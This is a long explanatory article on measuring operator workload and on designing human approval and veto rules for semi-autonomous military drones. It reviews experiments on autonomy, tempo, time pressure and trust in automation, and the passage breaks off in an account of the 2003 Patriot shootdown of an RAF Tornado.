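Signals would be easy to combine if they all measured the same thing with different errors. *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested whether they do, using 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Participants looked for threats, watched for changes on a map, or did both at once. The team recorded brain rhythms, heart activity, blood flow in the brain, frontal oxygenation and eye movements, and collected workload ratings.

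Several measures responded to the differences between tasks, and each gave consistent results for the same person. But the team found no general workload factor that made the measures rise and fall together across people. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014) analysed the same kind of data in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* and found several factors, each tied to a single response system, such as the heart or the eyes.

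These findings are compatible because two measures can both be sensitive to workload on average across a group without being correlated, which would require that the people who change most on one also tend to change most on the other. Suppose four operators move from low to high tempo. Variability falls sharply in Ana and Ben, and theta rises sharply in Ana and Carl, while Dee shows little change in either. Both averages move in the expected direction, but knowing whether an operator's variability fell sharply does not help to predict the change in theta, because theta rose sharply in one of the two operators with a sharp fall and in one of the two without.

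People may express the same effort through different bodily systems, or "workload" may be a name for several processes that often occur together. The second explanation fits the experiment's finding that eye fixation duration and an EEG index separated one task from two, while several other measures separated the two single tasks from each other but were less good at detecting the addition of a second. When Matthews and colleagues looked at changes between low and high workload, however, heart rate variability and frontal oxygenation formed what they tentatively called an effort factor, which is another reason to analyse changes within a person.

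Averaging five sensors may therefore hide the one that responds in a particular operator. If Ben's variability drops sharply and his other four signals stay flat, the average barely changes. *Measuring mental workload using physiological measures*, a systematic review of six measures, likewise concludes that none of them clearly discriminates mental workload on its own. So a designer has to find out which measures predict failure in the job, and for which operators.

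### A procedure for a supervisory post

1. **Record a baseline for each operator.** Measure her seated at rest and during low-tempo work, on at least two days, with the same posture and lighting as in the trial. Use the low-tempo session as the main reference, because rest mostly shows the difference between working and not working. Repeat it as she gains experience.

2. **Choose a few measures that cover different things.** A reasonable set is missed and late requests, response time on a secondary task, NASA-TLX ratings and one or two bodily signals. Log the event rate, speech, movement and screen brightness alongside them, so that an analyst can check other explanations for a peak.

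3. **Go one step beyond failure.** Record the signals during the same stepped trial that sets the local NASA-TLX limit, and add a step past the point where performance fails to see whether any signal falls again. Hold each step for at least five minutes, since variability needs a two-minute window and people need time to settle. Vary the order between operators, and return to low tempo at the end to measure drift.

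4. **Test on people and tasks the model has not seen.** Keep some operators, a later day and a different mission out of the training data. Compare the result with a simple model that uses only the event rate and the log of late requests. If sensors do not improve on that model's warnings, they add cost and false alarms for nothing.

5. **Write the rule for disagreements before the trial.** Otherwise people will tend to believe whichever measure favours the design they want.

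The survey *Human Mental Workload* notes that each class of measure captures only part of workload, so disagreement between measures can be informative. For a post with short deadlines, the quality and timing of decisions should count most, followed by the secondary task and ratings, with bodily signals last. Missed requests should never be excused because bodily signals look calm. A single alarming signal should lead to a check, not a redesign.

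| What the trial records | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions stay good, but secondary responses slow down and ratings rise | The operator is keeping up with extra effort | Add no more drones or tasks |
| Decisions get worse, but ratings stay low | She may not notice her errors, or may have lowered her standard | Treat the tempo as too high and review the decisions with her |
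| Late requests increase while a bodily signal falls | She may have given up part of the job | Treat it as overload |
| One bodily signal changes and nothing else does | Movement, speech, light or a sensor fault is possible | Check the log and repeat the step |

Suppose the operator in the valley answers every request correctly at three a minute and her RMSSD matches her low-tempo baseline, but her response time on radio checks has doubled from two seconds to four and her workload rating has risen by 20 points. Under this rule, the designer should plan for at most three requests a minute, even though the heart sensor shows no strain.

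## Experiments that vary autonomy and tempo together

A trial that raises the tempo step by step shows how much operators can handle with one version of a console, but not whether more autonomy would let them handle more. To find that out, a designer has to test at least two versions with different levels of autonomy, each at two or more tempos, because software that saves a lot of effort on a quiet patrol may save little in a rush.

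### How autonomy and tempo can interact

Suppose operators in the valley rate their workload with two versions of the drones. With low autonomy, the average rating rises from 40 to 70 as the tempo increases. With high autonomy, it rises from 30 to 45. Autonomy therefore saves 10 points at low tempo and 25 at high tempo. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is the difference between the two savings, 15 points:

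- Rating = 40 − 10A + 30T − 15AT

A is 1 for high autonomy and 0 for low, and T is 1 for high tempo and 0 for low. The last term is the interaction. Without it, the lines for high and low autonomy would be parallel on a graph of ratings against tempo. The table shows three possible patterns, all with low-autonomy ratings of 40 and 70.

| Pattern | High autonomy, low tempo | High autonomy, high tempo | Saving at low tempo | Saving at high tempo |
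|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | 30 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Diverging lines | 30 | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Crossing lines | 30 | 75 | 10 | −5 |

If the lines are parallel, a test on a quiet day correctly predicts the saving on a busy one. If they diverge, the test underestimates the saving. If they cross, the test favours the version that is worse on a busy day.

The pattern depends partly on which work the software removes. Suppose the operator spends 10 seconds of every minute adjusting routes and 20 seconds on each request. Software that takes over the routes saves her 10 seconds a minute at any tempo, so the lines are parallel. Software that cuts the time per request to 12 seconds saves 8 seconds a minute at one request a minute and 16 at two, so the lines diverge. If the software takes over the routes but adds 6 seconds of checking to each request, it saves 4 seconds a minute at the lower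 tempo but adds 2 at the higher one, so the lines cross.

Diverging lines in workload ratings should be interpreted with some caution, since equal differences in ratings may not mean equal differences in workload. If the 25 points between 45 and 70 represent the same difference in workload as the 10 points between 30 and 40, autonomy reduces workload by the same amount at both tempos. Crossing lines don't have this problem, since stretching parts of the scale cannot change which version has the higher rating.

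### Four drones at two tempos

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that varied both autonomy and tempo. Cummings and Mitchell later published handling and waiting times from the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

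Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that had to strike 19 targets in 30 minutes. Nine of the 12 were officers or officer cadets, but none had operated military drones. Each drone started with a workable plan that brought it to every target 30 seconds early. The operator had to arm and fire within short time windows, inspect the damage at some targets, keep the drones out of threat areas and answer text questions. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person used one of four versions of the software.

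| Version | Level of automation | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | Listed each drone's targets and times in a table |
| Timeline | 2 | Showed the same information as a visual timeline |
| Advisory | 4 | Added predictions of busy periods to the timeline, with advice on relieving them |
| Exception | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator cancelled within 30 seconds |

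Everyone worked at both tempos, in an order that varied between people. The slow session had 7 events that required a change of plan, such as a new target, a new threat area or a faulty drone, and the fast session had 13. In the fast session, some also came in groups of two or three within a minute. If each target and each of the 12 text questions counts as one event, the total rose by only 16%, from 38 to 44.

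The faster tempo lowered the performance score, which combined targets destroyed, damage inspections and penalties (p = .001). The software version had a marginal effect (p = .076). At the fast tempo, people with the exception version scored higher than people with the advisory version (p = .032), while at the slow tempo the versions did not differ significantly. These two comparisons do not establish that the gap between versions changed with tempo, because a difference can be significant at one tempo and not at the other even if its true size is the same at both. The interaction between version and tempo, which tests whether the gap changed, was not significant.

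The poor result for the advisory version surprised the researchers. Operators could ask to postpone a target's deadline, and a request made well in advance was more likely to succeed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the highlighted busy periods led operators to rearrange the whole schedule when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. These operators often kept asking for a delay until the last moment, when approval was unlikely, and did not consider how moving one target would affect later ones. Operators with the table version could not easily see problems far ahead in the schedule. They asked for delays only when they were about to miss a deadline, and their scores were about average.

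Mitchell and colleagues think this poor result may be specific to the design of the software, which put no limit on the number of busy periods it highlighted and did not show how uncertain its predictions were. The result doesn't mean that advice generally fails at high tempo. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which management by consent worked better than both manual control and management by exception. The advisory and exception versions differed in more than one way, because only the advisory version gave advice on busy periods and only the exception version fired by itself.

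The evidence is weak for one result that Mitchell and colleagues emphasise, that operators with the exception version destroyed more friendly targets. Across all sessions, operators attacked eight targets after a message had removed them from the list, seven of them at the fast tempo. Tempo had a significant effect (p = .034), but version did not (p = .878). Operators made the most errors with the table version, in which they fired every weapon themselves. Each fast session nominally offered three chances to make this mistake, or nine for each version, so one careless operator could have changed the ranking.

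At the fast tempo, some operators became overwhelmed. One gave up on a drone, left it circling for over seven minutes, and kept two others close to their planned routes. Another tried to manage all four and made mistakes with each, then did much better with three after abandoning the fourth. An average score for the fleet would not show whether an operator had neglected one drone completely or all four a little.

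### Three kinds of wait time

Mitchell and colleagues also measured wait time, which accumulates when a drone is idle or doing something that doesn't advance the mission. They divided it into three kinds:

- **Interaction wait time:** the drone waits while the operator works out what it should do and enters the command.
- **Queue wait time:** the drone waits because the operator is busy with another one, and she turns to it soon afterwards.
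- **Situation awareness wait time:** the drone waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs her.

Suppose a drone reaches its target while the operator is rerouting another. If she finishes the reroute after 20 seconds and takes 15 more to order the attack, the drone has spent 20 seconds in the queue and 15 in interaction. If she is instead free but doesn't notice the drone for two minutes, those two minutes are situation awareness wait time.

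| Kind of wait time | Effect of tempo | Effect of software version | Correlation with performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | p = .170 | p = .003 | −.26 |
| Queue | p = .001 | p = .063 | −.59 |
| Situation awareness | p = .001 | p = .144 | −.89 |

The software version most clearly affected interaction wait time, which was shorter with the advisory and exception versions than with the other two. But interaction wait time had the weakest link with performance and did not rise significantly with tempo. A faster tempo mainly increased waiting caused by queueing and by unnoticed problems. Queueing grew from 5% to 11% of all waiting, and unnoticed problems accounted for most of the rest. Software that makes each command quicker may therefore do little to reduce the delays that a fast tempo creates.

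The researchers counted a wait as a failure of situation awareness whenever it fitted neither of the other definitions, so the figures for unnoticed problems would probably include waits by a drone that the operator had deliberately abandoned, even if he knew exactly where it was circling. The correlation of −.89 is also partly a result of the scoring, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of wait time.

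### Ratings and response times in the MIT experiment

Participants completed the NASA-TLX, without its physical demand scale, after each session. Their workload ratings were higher at the fast tempo (p < .001) but did not differ significantly between versions with different levels of autonomy (p = .779).

The researchers also used the text questions as a secondary task. People answered more slowly at the fast tempo (p = .003), and here the version did matter (p = .002). People with the timeline or advisory version answered faster than those with the table, but people with the exception version were about as slow as those with the table, even though the software fired for them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this group needed more mental effort to keep track of a system that acted without them.

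Response times showed no significant interaction, so tempo may have had the same effect on them in every version. Mitchell and colleagues found that workload ratings increased significantly with tempo for every version except the table, and concluded that people with the table had a high workload at both tempos. That is plausible, because they had to scan the table constantly for changes. But a non-significant increase among three people is weak evidence that workload stayed the same, and their response times showed some sign of slowing (p = .089).

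### What three people per version cannot establish

Each person used only one version, so comparing the versions also meant comparing different groups of three people. If the three people who received the advisory version happened to be poor at scheduling, the software would look worse than it was. In a simple comparison of two groups of three, the averages have to differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is so large that about 99% of people using the better version would outperform the average user of the other. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference that would still matter in combat.

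The risk of false positives is also high, because the researchers tested ten outcomes and then compared individual versions at each tempo. Some of the marginal results probably arose by chance. The effect of tempo is more reliable, since all 12 people worked at both tempos and nearly every measure was worse at the higher one.

Mitchell and colleagues thought the timeline version probably offered the best value. Its users didn't score highest, but they performed moderately well, had some of the lowest workloads and rarely attacked the wrong targets. A larger experiment would have to confirm this before a designer could rely on it.

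### Consent and exception with 6 or 14 tasks a minute

In a larger experiment, 101 college students each supervised four simulated aircraft for an hour, under either management by consent or management by exception. They had 30 seconds to count symbols in images and 20 seconds to decide whether to authorise a weapon release. The software recommended an answer for both tasks and was right 80% of the time. The researchers varied the tempo by adding smaller tasks, such as responding to signals and looking up information, so that students had either 6 or 14 tasks a minute. About 25 students worked under each combination of approval rule and tempo.

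The average NASA-TLX score was 46.2 at the slow tempo and 57.1 at the fast one, and the approval rule had no significant effect on the score. Physical demand increased most with tempo, probably because students had to move the mouse more, while the increase in mental demand was small and not significant. The faster tempo was therefore partly a demand for faster clicking, which a better interface could reduce.

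The students' accuracy on the two main tasks fell from 80.9% to 77.1% at the fast tempo. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 80% of the time, so at that tempo the students did slightly worse than the software would have done alone. A designer who adds a human check should therefore measure whether it improves decisions at the tempo in question.

Students also left more items unopened at the fast tempo than at the slower one (an average of 8.4 against 3.9), and more under exception than under consent (7.1 against 5.1). Under exception, the software then carried out its own recommendation for each unopened item.

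Students at the fast tempo followed the software's advice on weapon releases less often, although researchers had expected busy people to rely on automation more. The overload may have reduced the students' trust in the software, or they may have preferred to rely on themselves when the work became difficult.

The researchers reported no significant interaction between approval rule and tempo. An experiment of this size has a margin of error of roughly 12 points on an interaction in workload ratings, so it could have missed a fairly large one. The fast tempo also added only small tasks that the software did not support, while the image and weapon tasks kept the same pace. Any reduction in workload from the software would therefore be about the same at both tempos, as with software that takes over only the routes.

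### More explanation with less time

Another way to support an operator is to explain the software's advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision and varied the amount of explanation. If a decision takes the same amount of work under both limits, the shorter limit roughly doubles the time pressure.

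The task was to choose the best vehicle for a mission and to accept or reject the software's choice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a later experiment with this kind of task, in which participants compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. They also had to consider how much each factor mattered and whether conditions such as rain would affect it. The fuller explanation showed which conditions the software had taken into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

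With only 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. More explanation made them more accurate but did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. This is close to the parallel pattern, in which explanation helps equally at both tempos. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even a detailed explanation.

The gain in accuracy may also come mostly from accepting more good advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that explanation made people more inclined to agree with the software, both in this experiment and in an earlier one. Suppose the drones' software makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. With little explanation, the operator accepts 60 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so she makes 75 correct decisions. With more explanation, she accepts 69 and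 rejects 16, so she makes 85. Her accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but she catches only one more error. For an armed drone, a designer should report the acceptance of right recommendations and the rejection of wrong ones separately, because accepting a bad attack is usually worse than delaying a good one.

### Planning software that sets the tempo

Autonomy can itself increase the tempo if the software keeps prompting the operator to review its work. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied people supervising several unmanned vehicles with a planner that could produce a new schedule within seconds. They set the planner to prompt the operator to compare a new schedule with the current one only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Frequent prompts raised workload and lowered overall system performance.

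If each comparison takes 15 seconds, prompts every 30 seconds take up half of the operator's time, while prompts every two minutes take up an eighth. A planner that finds slightly better routes twice a minute may take more of the operator's attention than the improvement justifies.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 people change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. People changed the setting in 62% of the missions. Neither utilisation nor workload ratings now differed significantly between the starting intervals, and Clare and colleagues conclude that people had successfully regulated their own workload.

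People found the fewest targets when the starting interval was 30 seconds, although they reviewed schedules about equally often in all three conditions. The starting interval also influenced their later choices. In missions that started at 30 seconds, the median interval over the whole mission was still 30 seconds. Frequent prompts may have interrupted other work even when people ignored them, but the experiment did not test this.

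Together, the two experiments suggest that frequent prompts raise workload only when operators can't change them. However, this compares a significant result in one experiment with a non-significant one in another, and more than half of the people in the second had used the simulator in an earlier experiment. A proper test would randomly assign people to fixed or adjustable prompts. Meanwhile, for the valley, a designer could start with a moderate interval between prompts and let the operator postpone new schedules. The operator would need a separate alarm for events that can't wait.

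### Automation that operators switch on themselves

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army experiment in which 17 aviators, with an average of about 2,200 flight hours, completed four five-minute trials of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources, and could choose when to automate any of these tasks. The software also suggested automation when performance fell below a threshold.

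The automation was either 70% or 90% reliable. Task load changed within each trial in one of two orders, 3-9-6-9-3 or 9-3-9-6-9, where higher numbers mean harder work. If the five periods were equally long, the average load was 6.0 in one order and 7.2 in the other. The comparison therefore mixes the order of the load with its average and, unlike the MIT experiment, does not separate low tempo from high tempo.

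The aviators used automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, and the order of load made no significant difference either. When they used automation for 10% more of the time, their task score rose by 1.06 points on average (p < .001), but their workload ratings did not fall (p = .957). Ranes and colleagues suggest that they kept monitoring the automation even when it performed reliably, much as drivers have to watch a partly automated car.

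Another explanation is that the aviators turned to automation when the work became harder. They were more likely to accept a suggestion when their workload was high, with an average rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. If automation lowers an operator's rating by 10 points, but she uses it only when her rating would otherwise be 10 points higher, her ratings will be the same with and without it. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that automation saved no effort. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomizing when automation is available.

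Aviators' use of automation also depended on the task. They switched it on without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Giving them automation for every task would therefore not have ensured that they used all of it. Ranes and colleagues also recorded heart activity, pupil size and gaze but left them out of this analysis, so their results do not yet show how these signals respond to load and automation together.

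### Which pattern the evidence favours

| Experiment | Design | Tempo range | Workload result | Performance result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12 people, four software versions | 7 or 13 replanning events in 30 minutes | Ratings rose with tempo and were similar across versions | Fell with tempo; marginal effect of version, no significant interaction |
| Consent against exception | 101 students, two approval rules | 6 or 14 tasks a minute | Ratings rose with tempo and were similar under both rules | Accuracy fell with tempo; people left more items unopened under exception |
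| Tatasciore and Loft | More or less explanation | 25 or 12 seconds per decision | Rose with time pressure | Accuracy fell with time pressure; explanation helped but did not offset it |
| Cummings and colleagues | Fixed prompts from a planner | Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds | Rose with frequent prompts | Fell with frequent prompts |
| Clare and colleagues | 29 people, adjustable prompts | Starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds | No significant difference | Fewest targets found when starting at 30 seconds |
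| Ranes and colleagues | 17 aviators, optional automation, two reliability levels | Two orders of three difficulty levels | No lower with more automation use | Rose with more automation use |

The most consistent finding is that a faster tempo raises workload and harms performance, whatever support operators have. The evidence that autonomy reduces workload is much weaker. The MIT experiment and the experiment with students found no difference in workload ratings between their versions, and the aviators' ratings did not fall when they used more automation. None of these experiments found the diverging pattern, in which autonomy saves the most effort when the tempo is fastest.

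The available results tentatively suggest that higher tempo raises workload by about the same amount at each level of autonomy, and that the level of autonomy makes little difference to workload. The experiments had too few participants to rule out a moderate interaction between autonomy and tempo. Also, in the two experiments that compared approval rules or levels of support at two tempos, the software did not handle most of the extra events at the higher tempo. Stronger autonomy could still reduce workload more at high tempo than at low tempo if it reliably handles a share of the requests that multiply as tempo rises.

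The level of autonomy that works best at a slow tempo may also not be the best at a fast one. In the MIT experiment, the advisory version performed about as well as the others at the slow tempo but worst at the fast one, possibly because operators did not have time to use the advice. For moral decisions, such as whether to fire, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* describes the role of time pressure and AI autonomy as insufficiently explored. Designers should not assume that more autonomy will help an operator who is already struggling with the tempo.

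### Choosing the versions and tempos for a test

A test for the valley could compare the current drones with a proposed version that differs in only one respect, such as who chooses the drone for an attack. If the proposed version also had a different map, researchers couldn't tell which change affected the results.

Two tempos are too few, because the benefit may appear only between them. Suppose operators miss the following shares of requests:

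| Requests a minute | Current version | Proposed version | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| 6 | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

A test at only one and six requests a minute would show almost no benefit from the new version, because the work is easy with either version at one a minute and too much with either at six. Testing at four tempos would show that the new version helps at around four requests a minute, which could decide whether it is worth buying.

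The designer has to set these rates by the events in the valley, before the software filters them. If the new drones settle half of the reports themselves, their operator should receive fewer requests, which is part of the benefit. Adding harder cases until she is as busy as before would remove the effect the test is meant to measure.

Extra events should come from more than one source. In some runs, the designer can add suspected launchers, which the software helps to assess, and in others radio calls, which the operator handles without the software's help. She can also deliver the same number of events evenly or in bursts. These variations matter because a result obtained with evenly spaced launchers may not hold when headquarters calls three times during an attack.

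### Including failures

Automation that never fails during testing will appear to perform better than it will in service. Experiments should include both drone failures and planning software failures at low and high tempo, since Onnasch's meta-analysis suggests that people take over less well when more of the task was automated.

Each operator can meet an unexpected failure for the first time only once, so the designer should divide first failures evenly between versions and tempos and analyse them separately from later ones. If every first failure happened at low tempo, operators would already be more alert when they reached high tempo.

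A test needs about 140 bad recommendations per version to distinguish reliably between a version in which operators approve 5% of bad attacks and one in which they approve 15%. It needs more if the same people judge many of them. The MIT experiment had nine nominal chances per version at the fast tempo. Researchers who cannot include enough failures should report the errors individually and not use them to rank the versions.

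### Sample size and analysis

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point interaction from the invented ratings. Suppose also that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and that any two ratings from the same person correlate at 0.6. The number of operators needed then depends mainly on how many conditions each one completes.

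| Design with two versions and two tempos | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| Each operator uses one version at one tempo | About 225 |
| Each operator uses one version at both tempos | About 48 |
| Each operator uses both versions at both tempos | About 25 |

If the interaction is half as large, all of these numbers are roughly four times as high. Having each operator use both versions is therefore attractive when trained crews are scarce, but it takes more training, and habits from one version can carry over to the other. Half of the operators should start with each version, and everyone should practise until their performance stops improving. If carry-over is likely to be strong, it is safer to give each operator one version and recruit more people.

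Before the trial, the designer should choose one main measure, such as the share of requests that operators answer correctly and on time. Ratings, secondary-task responses and the three kinds of wait time can help explain the result. A mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between operators, can estimate the effects of version, tempo and their interaction, with order as a further factor. For a measure such as answered requests, the model should be one suited to counts or proportions. With four tempos, it also has to allow for a nonlinear effect of tempo.

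The analyst should report the size of the interaction with a confidence interval. In the example with 25 operators, an estimated interaction of 15 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25. If another trial gave an estimate of 3 points with an interval from −12 to 18, "no significant interaction" would be true, but the designer would learn very little from it, because the new version could still be much better or noticeably worse in a rush.

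The decision should rest on performance at the highest tempo the post is likely to face, say four requests a minute. At that tempo, the designer could require the new version to reduce missed requests by at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, and could cap the rate of wrongly approved attacks. If the test has too few bad recommendations to check that cap, the new version should not yet control weapons, however much it lowers operators' workload ratings.

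## Approval and veto when seconds count

Drones that ask an operator before attacking need a rule for requests she doesn't answer in time. Under consent, they wait for her approval, while under management by exception (the veto rule), they go ahead with the attack. Under full delegation, the drones attack without asking. When requests are rare, consent and veto lead to much the same attacks, because the operator can review every request before its deadline. The results diverge when requests arrive faster than she can review them.

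### Five attacks announced at once

Suppose the drones' software announces five attacks at the same moment. The operator needs 12 seconds to review each one, and under the veto rule she has 30 seconds to cancel any of them. When the countdowns end, she has reviewed two attacks and is halfway through the third, so three go ahead without a full review.

| Rule | Attacks she reviews first | Chance of stopping one wrong attack | Chance that one urgent attack happens within 30 s |
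|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5 | 100% | 40% |
| Veto | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Full delegation | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The percentages assume that she reviews the attacks in random order and that a complete review always reveals a mistake. When she is overloaded, good attacks are delayed if each one needs her consent, and bad attacks go ahead if they proceed unless she vetoes them, so the choice depends on which error is worse. The valley example favours consent, because a launcher that escapes may turn up again, but nobody can undo an attack on a farmer's tractor.

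To review all five attacks under the veto rule, the operator would need either a 60-second window or six-second reviews. Shorter reviews may stop more wrong attacks even if they are less thorough. Suppose a 12-second review catches 90% of wrong attacks and a six-second review catches 60%. Reviewing two of the five attacks for 12 seconds each would stop 36% of the wrong ones on average, while reviewing all five for six seconds each would stop 60%. A designer would have to measure how much accuracy falls, because six-second reviews that catch fewer than 36% would stop fewer wrong attacks than the longer reviews.

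Another solution is a single control that pauses every countdown. If the operator takes three seconds to press it, her reviews finish between 15 and 63 seconds after the announcement, and no attack goes ahead before she has reviewed it. During the pause, each attack needs her approval, whereas under the veto rule it would go ahead unless she stopped it. The software should start the pause automatically when more than two attacks are pending, since an operator who is busy with a radio call may not notice the burst.

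### When a low workload rating is a warning

Under the veto rule, checking is optional. At five attacks a minute, an operator who gives each one 12 seconds is busy all the time and will probably rate her workload as high. One who lets every countdown run out has nothing to do and may rate hers as low. If the software makes no mistakes during the trial, both get the same results, and the second operator's post looks better designed because her workload rating is lower.

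A low workload rating can mean that the operator has stopped checking requests. In an experiment with 101 students, those under the veto rule left more items unopened than those under the consent rule, although their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Designers should log whether the operator opened each request and whether she finished reviewing it before the deadline. Trials should also include attacks that she ought to cancel, because she can open a request without paying attention to it.

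An operator who does check still has to decide when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, examined this problem for a future air traffic control system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. The drone operator has little evidence for an early veto and may stop a good attack, but if she waits for a clearer picture, she may have no time left to act on it.

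### Approvals that miss the problem

Requiring consent ensures that someone approves each action, but that person may not understand what she is approving. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. In each descent, either the instructions had incompatible goals or the automation carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the action.

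Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. The operator in the valley could likewise approve an attack by one drone without noticing that the software will also move a second drone to cover the gap. An approval request should therefore list every resulting change, including those to other drones.

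*Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* compared consent and exception in an unmanned aircraft simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people who were neither. Performance, workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the two rules. In the MIT experiment, attacks on friendly targets were too rare to rank the software versions. The rules have the same effect whenever operators keep up, so a test at a comfortable tempo is weak evidence of how they compare during a burst.

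### Following advice in a hurry

An operator who has no time for a full review may simply accept the software's recommendation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found that people who had to find targets quickly in a simulated drone task depended more on the software's advice than people with more time. This greater dependence improved their results when the software was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

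Time pressure can lead people to make better use of a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply with the aid and did as well as or better than it would have alone.

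Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested software advice under time pressure in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. In the first experiment, the software's advice came before the inspection, and the shorter limit harmed performance with or without advice. In the second, the advice came afterward, and the shorter limit harmed only participants who worked without it. People and software together still mostly did worse than the software alone.

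A later experiment helps explain the disagreement. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, participants also had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Average accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. The hurried participants showed no sign of depending more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments applied much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the software. Their aid was also only moderately reliable, so ignoring some of its advice made sense.

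The figures support that explanation. Participants who accepted every recommendation would have been right 85% of the time, worse than people achieved in ten seconds and about the same as in five. Following advice helps hurried operators only if the advice is clearly better than their own hurried judgement.

Like a veto rule, the experiment also had a default, and participants who did not answer in time were counted as answering "no threat". The shorter limit increased missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by only 4.0. Part of the increase in misses may therefore have come from participants running out of time.

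Using software more often doesn't necessarily mean trusting it more. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that people in a strike-planning task used the automation more under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. The students who supervised four aircraft followed advice on weapon releases less often at the faster tempo. Designers therefore can't assume that time pressure will either increase or decrease operators' reliance on software.

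Applied to the valley, the second luggage experiment suggests showing the operator the vehicle first and the label "launcher" only after she has made her own judgement. This would make every request take longer, and the evidence comes from single images with no queue. A designer should test this order on bursts of requests before adopting it.

### Pilots who kept the decision to fire

Leaving the last step to a person might also help them stay alert to the rest of the job. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots steered a simulated aircraft along a path, corrected faults on a panel of lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target, and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

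Pilots responded to panel faults in an average of 3.28 seconds when they kept the decision to fire and 3.81 seconds under full automation, but they steered more accurately under full automation. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Hancock takes the results as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot, but accepts that it is hard to weigh a half-second faster response against less accurate steering.

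The difference in response time has another possible explanation. Under full automation, pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and keeping count may have slowed them down. They did not have to keep count under partial automation.

The tempo was also slow, averaging one target and two panel faults a minute. The experiment suggests that approving an occasional weapon release need not slow a pilot's other work, but it doesn't show that a pilot could approve five at once.

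### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto shots.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years as a psychologist working with Army air defence. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but began to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot faced ballistic missiles too fast for people to control each step of an engagement.

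The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, four times the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues gave for a Patriot veto.

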